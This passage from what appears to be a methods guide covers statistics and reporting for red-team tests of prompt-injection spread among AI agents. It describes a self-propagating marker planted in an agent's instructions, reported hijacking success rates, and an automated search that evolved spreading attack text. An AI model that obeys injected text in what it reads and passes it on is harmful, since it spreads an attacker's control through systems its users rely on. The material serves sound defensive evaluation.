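Whether to resample runs or workflows depends on what the result is meant to describe. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy more generally, and asks evaluators to say which they are estimating. Resampling only the runs within each workflow shows how much the result might change if the researchers repeated the same 36 workflows, while resampling the workflows shows how much it might change if they used 36 others of the same kind. The statistical models in Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation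 Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) can also separate the variation by source, which helps a tester decide whether to add runs or scenarios. No calculation from the invented test can show what would happen on a different task.

### Intervals for 20 runs

The textbook interval for a rate takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It fails for small samples and extreme rates. For 18 correct results in 20 runs, it extends to 103%, and for 0 in 20 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

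[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the results for the invented test. The last row combines the two Wilson intervals above it using a standard method.

| Invented test | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached hop 1 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48% to 85% |
| Runs that reached hop 2 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26% to 66% |
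| Runs that reached hop 3 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11% to 47% |
| Correct results, clean runs | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| Correct results, seeded runs | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34% to 74% |
| Task corruption | 35 points | about 7 to 57 points |

The marker almost certainly did some damage, because the interval for the difference between clean and seeded runs excludes zero. That interval is the one to check, since the separate intervals for clean and seeded runs overlap between 70% and 74%, and a tester comparing them by eye could mistake the overlap for no difference. The test cannot show whether the damage was slight or severe.

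### When nothing happens

If none of 20 runs shows an infection, the true rate could still be almost 14%, because a tester would see 20 clean runs about 5% of the time at that rate. If an outcome, such as a rare deep hop, has a 5% chance per run, 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 299 runs if its chance per run is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of prompts needed in a safety benchmark.

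If no run had an infection, the bootstrap can't show the uncertainty in the infection rate, because every resampled set of runs also has no infections and the interval is zero to zero.

A result of zero successes also applies only to the attack tested. *Learning to Inject* (2026) lists attack success rates for several standard injection texts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 144 cases for each. Two of the texts never succeeded, though by the Wilson method their true success rates could be as high as 2.6%. A third text succeeded 3.4% of the time.

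Evidence also becomes scarcer along the chain. In the invented test, E can meet the marker only after D is infected, which happened in 45% of runs, so the tester would need about 130 runs to observe 59 in which D was infected. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* had the same problem, with only 11.6% of its runs in the group of interest, so collecting 164 of those would take about 1,405 runs. A tester who wants to know how E responds can avoid most of these runs by giving E infected text directly, but this measures a conversion rate, not the chance that a whole chain succeeds.

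### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems usually takes many more runs than showing that an attack can work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation for the number of runs of each system:

runs per arm = 16 × variance / gap²

Each arm, or side of the comparison, needs about 16 × variance/gap² runs, where the gap is the true difference between the arms. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate r, the variance is r(1 − r), and the tester can use the average for the two arms. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the average variance is (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125, so each arm needs 16 × 0.125/0.1² = 200 runs.

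| True rates of correct results in the invented test | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 90% in clean runs, 55% in seeded runs | 22 |
| 55% in seeded runs, 75% after adding a check on messages | 87 |
| 90% in clean runs, 80% after adding the check | 200 |

The test had just enough runs to detect the damage done by the marker. It would need far more to tell whether the check on messages helps, and more still to measure how much the check harms normal work (the last row). An owner has to know the size of that harm to decide whether to install the check.

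Needing this many runs is not unusual. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, and found that two runs of the same combination typically differed by more than the combinations' averages did. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling such agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Even a larger model, which scored clearly higher on average, lost to the smaller one in 28% of single-run comparisons.

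*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) makes similar calculations for methods that improve agents automatically, using gaps typical of those reported in nine published papers. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark, while a gap of 6.6 points would take two to six. Many published improvements are therefore probably too small to detect with the number of runs used.

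Treating the items within a single run as repeated runs can make identical systems appear different. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems. A standard test found a significant difference in up to 26% of comparisons, instead of the expected rate of about 5%. The test correctly compared the two runs, but it did not account for how much each system varied from run to run.

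### Deciding in advance when to stop

Testers should fix the number of runs before starting. If a tester checks for a significant difference five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as one appears, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. A tester who wants to stop early can plan the checks in advance and apply a stricter significance threshold at each.

Stopping at the first infection also distorts the estimated infection rate. If the true rate is 5% per run and the tester reports one divided by the number of runs, the reported rate will average about 16%, because an infection in the first or second run produces a very high figure. Stopping early is fine for finding out whether infection is possible, but to estimate the rate, the tester should complete all the planned runs.

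Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend basing the number of runs on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Their own calculations used the largest gaps they happened to observe, which makes the required number of runs look too small. If an owner would install the check on messages only if it prevented at least 20 points of damage, the tester should plan for a 20-point gap, even when a pilot test shows 40.

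The plan should also specify how to handle crashed runs. If the marker makes agents loop until they time out, dropping those runs excludes some of the damage the tester is trying to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns against selecting the best run after seeing the results. Choosing the most alarming run in a security test is the same mistake.

The budget limits the number of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate from list prices that the same job cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, on the same model. At those prices, 400 runs would cost between $32 and $744, and a team of six such agents might cost six times as much. Large benchmarks are much more expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. They calculate that detecting a one-point improvement would typically take 36 runs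 of the 500-problem benchmark for each agent, or 18,000 attempts and more than 7 billion tokens.

A tester with a small budget should test for large differences. Twenty runs per arm are enough to show that separating the agents' memories cuts infections from 70% to 20%, but not to show which of two good filters is better.

### Repeated runs and repeated attempts

Testers repeat a run to estimate how often an attack succeeds. An attacker repeats an attempt because one success may be enough. If a single attempt has a chance r of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

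1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If the success rate per attempt, r, is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. The same runs can provide both figures, but an owner whose agents read incoming email all day needs the second one.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo to test agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks used malicious text in the agents' data and tried to make the agents carry out five tasks, which ranged from emailing a harmless message to an unknown recipient to downloading and running a malicious script. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

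If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80%, so nearly every attempt must have failed in some cases, while others took only a few attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues' results show the same pattern on ordinary tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. With five independent attempts at that rate, it would have solved 88% of problems at least once and only 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, because it could solve some problems reliably and others hardly ever.

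Testers should therefore repeat the attack on each scenario, count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and report the number of attempts, rather than put an average rate into the formula. Attempts on a live system are not independent either, because the agents remember earlier ones.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks got the same number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year rate under the old one. Patients on the new treatment would look healthier even if the treatment did nothing. Likewise, an attack that gets 25 attempts would look stronger than an equally good attack that gets only one.

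Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, it has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of 25 responses from a completely immune agent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent models the same harmful requests, unchanged. The measured success rate was 100% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% with a stricter judge model, and 42% after an informal manual review. A tester who reports the best of several attempts should therefore have a person read each success that decides the result.

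A determined attacker will also change the attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against the same Claude model on some of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment and tested them on the others. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The two CAISI experiments used different tasks, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but a better attack seems to have raised the success rate much more than 25 repetitions did.

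CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports on a much larger effort, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. That result is less informative than it sounds because each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts. Even if each attempt independently had only a 0.02% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be about 98%. The number of successes is more useful, and CAISI found that it differed sharply between models.

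### How hard the attacker tried

Infection rates in published tests depend on how much work went into the attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports this work unusually clearly. An AI agent proposed a wording for the attack, tried it on simulated workflows, studied why it failed and revised it, with people stepping in when the agent stalled. The searches had no fixed budget. A search succeeded, and ended, when a wording spread to a second assistant both in the six workflows used for the search and in six others the agent had not worked on. The longest of the four successful searches, on GPT-5.6 Luna, took 4,002 development jobs. A fifth, on Grok 4.6, had not succeeded after 571 jobs, when the researchers stopped it because of the cost.

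These figures roughly measure the attacker's effort, but each comes from a single search, and a second search on Luna might have needed far fewer jobs or far more. They also apply to only one search method, which an attacker might improve. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the ideas they bred as "somewhat costly to construct", but attackers would need less effort if they shared successful texts. In the CAISI competition, some attacks worked on several models, and those that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones.

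When a search runs thousands of jobs, some texts do well partly by luck. The tester therefore has to measure the winning text again on fresh scenarios, as with the worst entry point. *Share-Borne AI Virus* did this by keeping its 36 test workflows out of the search.

The failed search does not show that Grok 4.6 is immune. The search against Luna had similarly low success at a comparable stage, but the researchers eventually found an attack that established itself in 38% of Luna assistants. When the Grok search stopped, its attack was reaching a second assistant in roughly a fifth of runs, which might be enough for an attacker who can send a document to many companies.

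Kaur provides a way to calculate how much a failed search is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that the search finds an attack if the system is vulnerable, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the system is safe, for example because the judge makes a mistake. After a failed search, the odds that the system is vulnerable change by the factor

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a tester thinks a system is as likely to be vulnerable as not, and uses a search that finds an attack in 60% of vulnerable systems and never raises a false alarm. A failed search multiplies the odds of vulnerability by 0.4, so the chance that the system is vulnerable falls from 50% to 29%. If the search found an attack in only 5% of vulnerable systems, a failed search would lower the chance only to 49%.

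Adding attempts does little to improve a weak search if they all use the same kind of text. Kaur's calculation assumes that the attempts are approximately independent, but 500 versions of one idea may all fail for the same reason. A search that is more varied, or that adapts to the system's responses, raises q₁ more than additional similar attempts would.

A failed search shows that one method, with a stated budget, did not find an attack that met a stated criterion. This helps compare two versions of a system if the tester gives each the same budget and repeats both searches. It can also rule out success by careless attackers whose methods are weaker than the tester's.

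To judge how much evidence of safety a failed search provides, the tester can run the same search on a system known to be vulnerable. This could be a copy of the agents with the defences switched off, or a model with a known attack. Luna is one such model, and a search that stopped after 571 jobs would have missed its weakness.

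## What a report of the results should contain

Another tester should be able to repeat a blast radius test from the report alone, and a sceptical system owner should be able to find the test's weakest step. Small omissions can prevent both. For example, Microsoft Research's account of its relay attack leaves out the number of attempts.

### What another tester needs

| Item | What to state | Risk if it is missing |
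|---|---|---|
| Models and settings | exact versions, hosting company, temperature, harness, standing instructions | a repeat tests a different system |
| Contact map | who reads whose messages, files and memory, including links found during the runs | lack of contact looks like resistance |
| Seeded agent | which one, why, and which agents the tester never seeded | one entry point stands in for the whole system |
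| Marker | its type, where the tester planted it, any tuning, failed seedings | a weak marker looks like a strong defence |
| Infection criterion | the written rule, and when the tester fixed it | the count depends on an unknown choice |
| Judge | model or person, and the errors in a hand-checked sample | false alarms may explain a low rate |
| Denominators | reads, encounters, links or runs, with the counts | 30% and 75% can describe the same test |
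| Runs | how many the tester planned, completed, lost to crashes and censored | dropped runs may be the worst ones |
| Attacker effort | attempts per scenario, search budget, searches that failed | 25 attempts get compared with one |
| Clean control | the same task without the marker, with the number of runs | ordinary failures count as damage |
| Dates | first and last day of testing | a model update goes unnoticed |

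A tester can print a harmless marker in full in the report. Text tuned to beat a particular model needs more care, because attacks that work on robust models often work on weaker ones too. The tester can describe such text in general terms in the public report and give the exact wording to the system's owner. If the report also includes a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, a reader who later obtains the text can confirm that it is the same one.

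Testers can't count on a security framework to list all this. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale. Non-determinism had the worst coverage of their nine categories, averaging 1.23 when they expected at least 2. The average is rough because they used generative AI to draft the threats before an expert review. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has the same gap, with no request for a number of runs.

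### Showing every run

In the invented six-agent test, the marker infected an average of 1.5 other agents per run. The table compares this system with two other invented systems that have the same average.

| Further agents infected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of the six-agent test | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs of system Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs of system Z | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

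Every attack on system Y leaves one or two infected agents to clean up. Attacks on system Z usually leave none, but if the marker gets past the first agent, it spreads to the whole team. Z therefore needs a better barrier at the first link, or an alarm that stops the whole system. Y might be tolerable as it is, unless one of the infected agents handles payments.

The six-agent test has a median of 1 and a worst result of 4 out of 5. These figures help, but a median can also mislead. Z has a median of 0 even though it loses every agent in 30% of runs. A report can list the counts in one line when there are 20 runs, or show them in a histogram when there are 2,000. It should always give the number of runs next to the worst result.

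### The invented test as a one-page finding

This finding is invented, as is the test it describes.

A harmless marker in agent A's standing instructions spread to at least one other agent in 14 of 20 runs. Correct results fell from 90% without the marker to 55% with it. Most of the extra failures occurred when the marker reached agent D, which writes the final data file.

The marker was an instruction to each agent to end its work with a meaningless code, new for every run, and to ask the next reader to do the same. An agent counted as infected if its work or memory contained both the code and the request. One person applied this rule by reading all 40 cases in which a clean agent encountered the marker.

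| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per read | 30 of 100 | 30% | not calculated |
| Infections per encounter | 30 of 40 | 75% | 57% to 87% |
| Runs that reached hop 1 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Runs that reached hop 2 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Runs that reached hop 3 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Still infected after one restart | 18 of 30 | 60% | not calculated |
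| Still infected after two restarts | 15 of 30 | 50% | not calculated |
| Infected again after clean-up | 6 of 30 | 20% | not calculated |
| Task corruption | 18 of 20 correct without the marker, 11 of 20 with it | 35 points | about 7 to 57 points |

The marker infected an average of 1.5 further agents per run (interval about 1 to 2). In the two worst runs, it infected B, C, D and either E or F. The final result was wrong in seven of the nine runs in which the marker reached D, and in two of the other 11.

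The tester seeded only A, on one task, and did not tune the marker or try a harmful instruction. Because the marker started in A's instructions, the test did not measure how an attacker would reach A. Nobody followed the 15 remaining infected agents beyond the second restart, and no second person checked the decisions about which agents were infected.

The owner should trial a check on what D reads from B. All nine infections of D came through that link, and they led to the five infections of E and F, so a perfect check would have prevented 14 of the 30 infections. Failures would probably also fall from nine in 20 towards the two in 20 seen in clean runs. The trial should include clean runs, because the check may block good work. After a real incident, staff should clear the shared files as well as the agents' memories, since six agents caught the marker again when only the memories were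 cleared.

A simpler repair, a script that deletes stray lines from D's file, would look just as good in a repeat of this test. The program that reads the file rejects it because of the extra line, so the script would restore most of the correct results. But it would do nothing against an attacker who asks for a false figure. A recommendation should still make sense with a different marker, so the finding is about the link between B and D.

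### One score or several measures

A single score is useful for triage because a security team with 200 open problems can't study 200 tables before choosing where to start. It is also useful for tracking one system over time. If a team repeats the same test every month with the same weights, a drop from 80 to 65 is a good reason to look more closely.

Sharma and colleagues propose such a score for each test scenario:

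SecurityScore = 100 − (CompromiseRate × W₁ + HarmSeverity × W₂ + DetectionDelay × W₃ + …)

The compromise rate is the share of agents compromised. Harm severity runs from 0 to 5, and detection delay is how long the system takes to detect the attack. Sharma and colleagues suggest tuning the weights so that an ideal system scores near 100, but they don't give values for the weights.

The table applies two sets of weights to two invented systems. It measures delay in rounds, up to a maximum of four.

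| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Harm severity | 1 | 4 |
| Detection delay | 2 | 2 |
| Score with weights 60, 4 and 5 | 100 − (36 + 4 + 10) = 50 | 100 − (12 + 16 + 10) = 62 |
| Score with weights 20, 12 and 5 | 100 − (12 + 12 + 10) = 66 | 100 − (4 + 48 + 10) = 38 |

Q scores 12 points safer than P with the first weights and 28 points less safe with the second. Neither set of weights is absurd, and both give the worst possible system a score of 0. The share of agents compromised is 40 percentage points higher in P, while harm is three points higher in Q. The ranking therefore depends on whether one point of harm matters more than about 13 percentage points of compromised agents. An owner can decide that, but only if the report gives the measures separately.

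The score also depends on the size of the system. Sharma and colleagues count the seeded agent as compromised, so a six-agent team in which nothing spreads still has a compromise rate of one-sixth. With the first set of weights, that team loses 10 points, while a 60-agent team in which nothing spreads loses 1.

A report should therefore present the separate measures first. If it also gives a combined score, it should list the weights, which *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* omits for the score behind its 89-fold gap. It also helps to set a limit for each measure in advance, so that a low infection rate can't offset a deleted database.

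### What CVSS 4.0 can record

Security teams already rate the severity of ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 with a composite score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The current version, 4.0, dates from 1 November 2023, and the US National Vulnerability Database now supports it (NVD, *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*). The non-profit organisation FIRST owns the system and wrote its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its "vector string" too, a compact list of the ratings behind it. Testers who invent their own composite scores could usefully publish the underlying ratings as well.

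CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent systems", meaning any affected systems outside it. For subsequent systems, an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as None, Low or High. These ratings can show that a compromise crossed a boundary and what kind of harm it did there. They don't include the number of agents infected, the number of hops or the share of runs in which the compromise spread. The confidentiality rating is High whether one downstream agent leaks everything or 50 do.

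CVSS can score a chain of flaws, but only as if the chain succeeds. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) tells analysts to combine the easiest conditions for entry with the worst impact, and to list each flaw's own score beside the combined one. In the invented test, the marker reached hop 3 in a quarter of runs, but the combined score would be the same if it had done so in every run. The CVSS rating closest to a probability is Attack Requirements, which has two values, None and Present. Present covers attacks that may need several launches, such as those that depend on winning a race between two processes.

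Analysts also have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If a component serves only one other system, FIRST treats the two as a single system, as with a database that only a smart speaker uses. In the invented test, only D reads B's work, so B and D might count as one system. An analyst could reasonably treat all six agents as one system, because they work together to produce one file. All the spread would then fall inside the vulnerable system, and the three subsequent-system ratings would be None. Another analyst could just as reasonably treat each agent as a separate system with its own permissions and rate the same infections as High.

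These ratings are also hard to apply to ordinary software. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a thread on the XWiki software project's forum, a poster struggles to apply them to a common attack on web browsers.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a software-security foundation, is developing AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security vendor, still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

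OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score of a flaw and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and access to tools. The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers are already using the flaw and is 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

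In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, a crafted message passes through a customer-facing agent and disrupts the agents behind it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 and a factor sum of 8, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25. The final score is 9.4, which is in the Critical band (9.0 and above).

Two of the ten factors relate most directly to spread. One rates interaction with other agents, from 0 for an isolated agent to 1 for complex orchestration. The other rates persistence, from 0 for no memory to 1 for memory that lasts across sessions. Both describe how the system is built, so their values stay the same whether a marker infects every agent or none. They also have little effect on the score. If the first factor were 0 in the cascading example, the score would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1.

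Test results can have a much larger effect through the mitigation factor. OWASP assumes that defences are weak unless the assessor can show that they work. If repeated runs justified the strong rating, the score in the example would fall to 6.3, in the Medium band. But the factor has only three values, and OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional. The assessor must also decide how little spread counts as strong mitigation, because OWASP sets no threshold.

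For the CVSS part of the score, OWASP tells analysts to rate subsequent systems by everything the compromised agent can reach, which is potential reach. But FIRST tells them to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, which is closer to realised spread. The cascading example is hard to follow on this point because it describes the first agent as uncompromised and only passing the message on, yet its vector rates that agent's loss of availability as High.

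AIVSS can still help with triage. When a flaw has a low CVSS score but a large uplift, it may be better to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. AIVSS is less useful for ranking serious problems. Of OWASP's first six worked examples, two are in the Critical band under CVSS and five are under AIVSS. OWASP also warns against ranking scores within a band and against averaging them.

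### Comparing two reports

If two reports use different infection criteria, both sets of logs should be rescored with the same one. Without the logs, a fair comparison may be impossible. When the systems differ in size, conversion rates per encounter are easier to compare than infections per run, and hop survival is comparable only up to the deepest hop that both systems allow. Each report should also give results for its worst entry point, with the same number of attempts in both reports.

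Even then, a difference may come from the markers. Suppose one team's marker infects 30% of readers in system X and another team's infects 10% in system Y. The teams can exchange markers and test again. If the first marker also infects 30% in Y and the second only 10% in X, the two systems are equally resistant and the first marker is better. The teams should tune each marker with the same effort on each system, because otherwise a system will look more resistant to a marker that was tuned for the other.

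The percentage of agents reached can be misleading when comparing systems of different sizes. In the invented test, the marker reached an average of 1.5 of the five other agents, or 30%. Counting the seeded agent makes it 2.5 of six, or 42%. If the owner adds 14 agents that never read anything from this team, the 30% falls to 8%, though the marker spreads as before. A better denominator is the number of agents the marker could reach from the seeded one, and the report should give that number beside the percentage.

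Percentages also give every agent equal weight. In the invented test, an infected C affects no other agent, while an infected D can ruin the final result. A percentage works best when the agents are similar and matter about equally, like the personal assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

### When nothing spreads

"The system contained the attack" is too strong a conclusion from 20 runs without detected spread. A tester could write instead: "With this marker seeded in A, no other agent met the infection criterion in 20 runs. The true rate of spread could still be as high as 14% of runs."

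The next sentence should say how many runs exposed a clean agent to the marker. If B or C read the marker in A's work in only 16 of the 20 runs, only those 16 are evidence that they resist it, and the upper limit for spread after exposure rises to about 17%. If A never passed the marker on, the report should say that the test did not measure the other agents' resistance. If a filter removed the marker before it reached an agent, the report should attribute the lack of spread to the filter and describe that agent as untested.

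The report should also say whether the same marker spreads in a copy of the system with its defences switched off.
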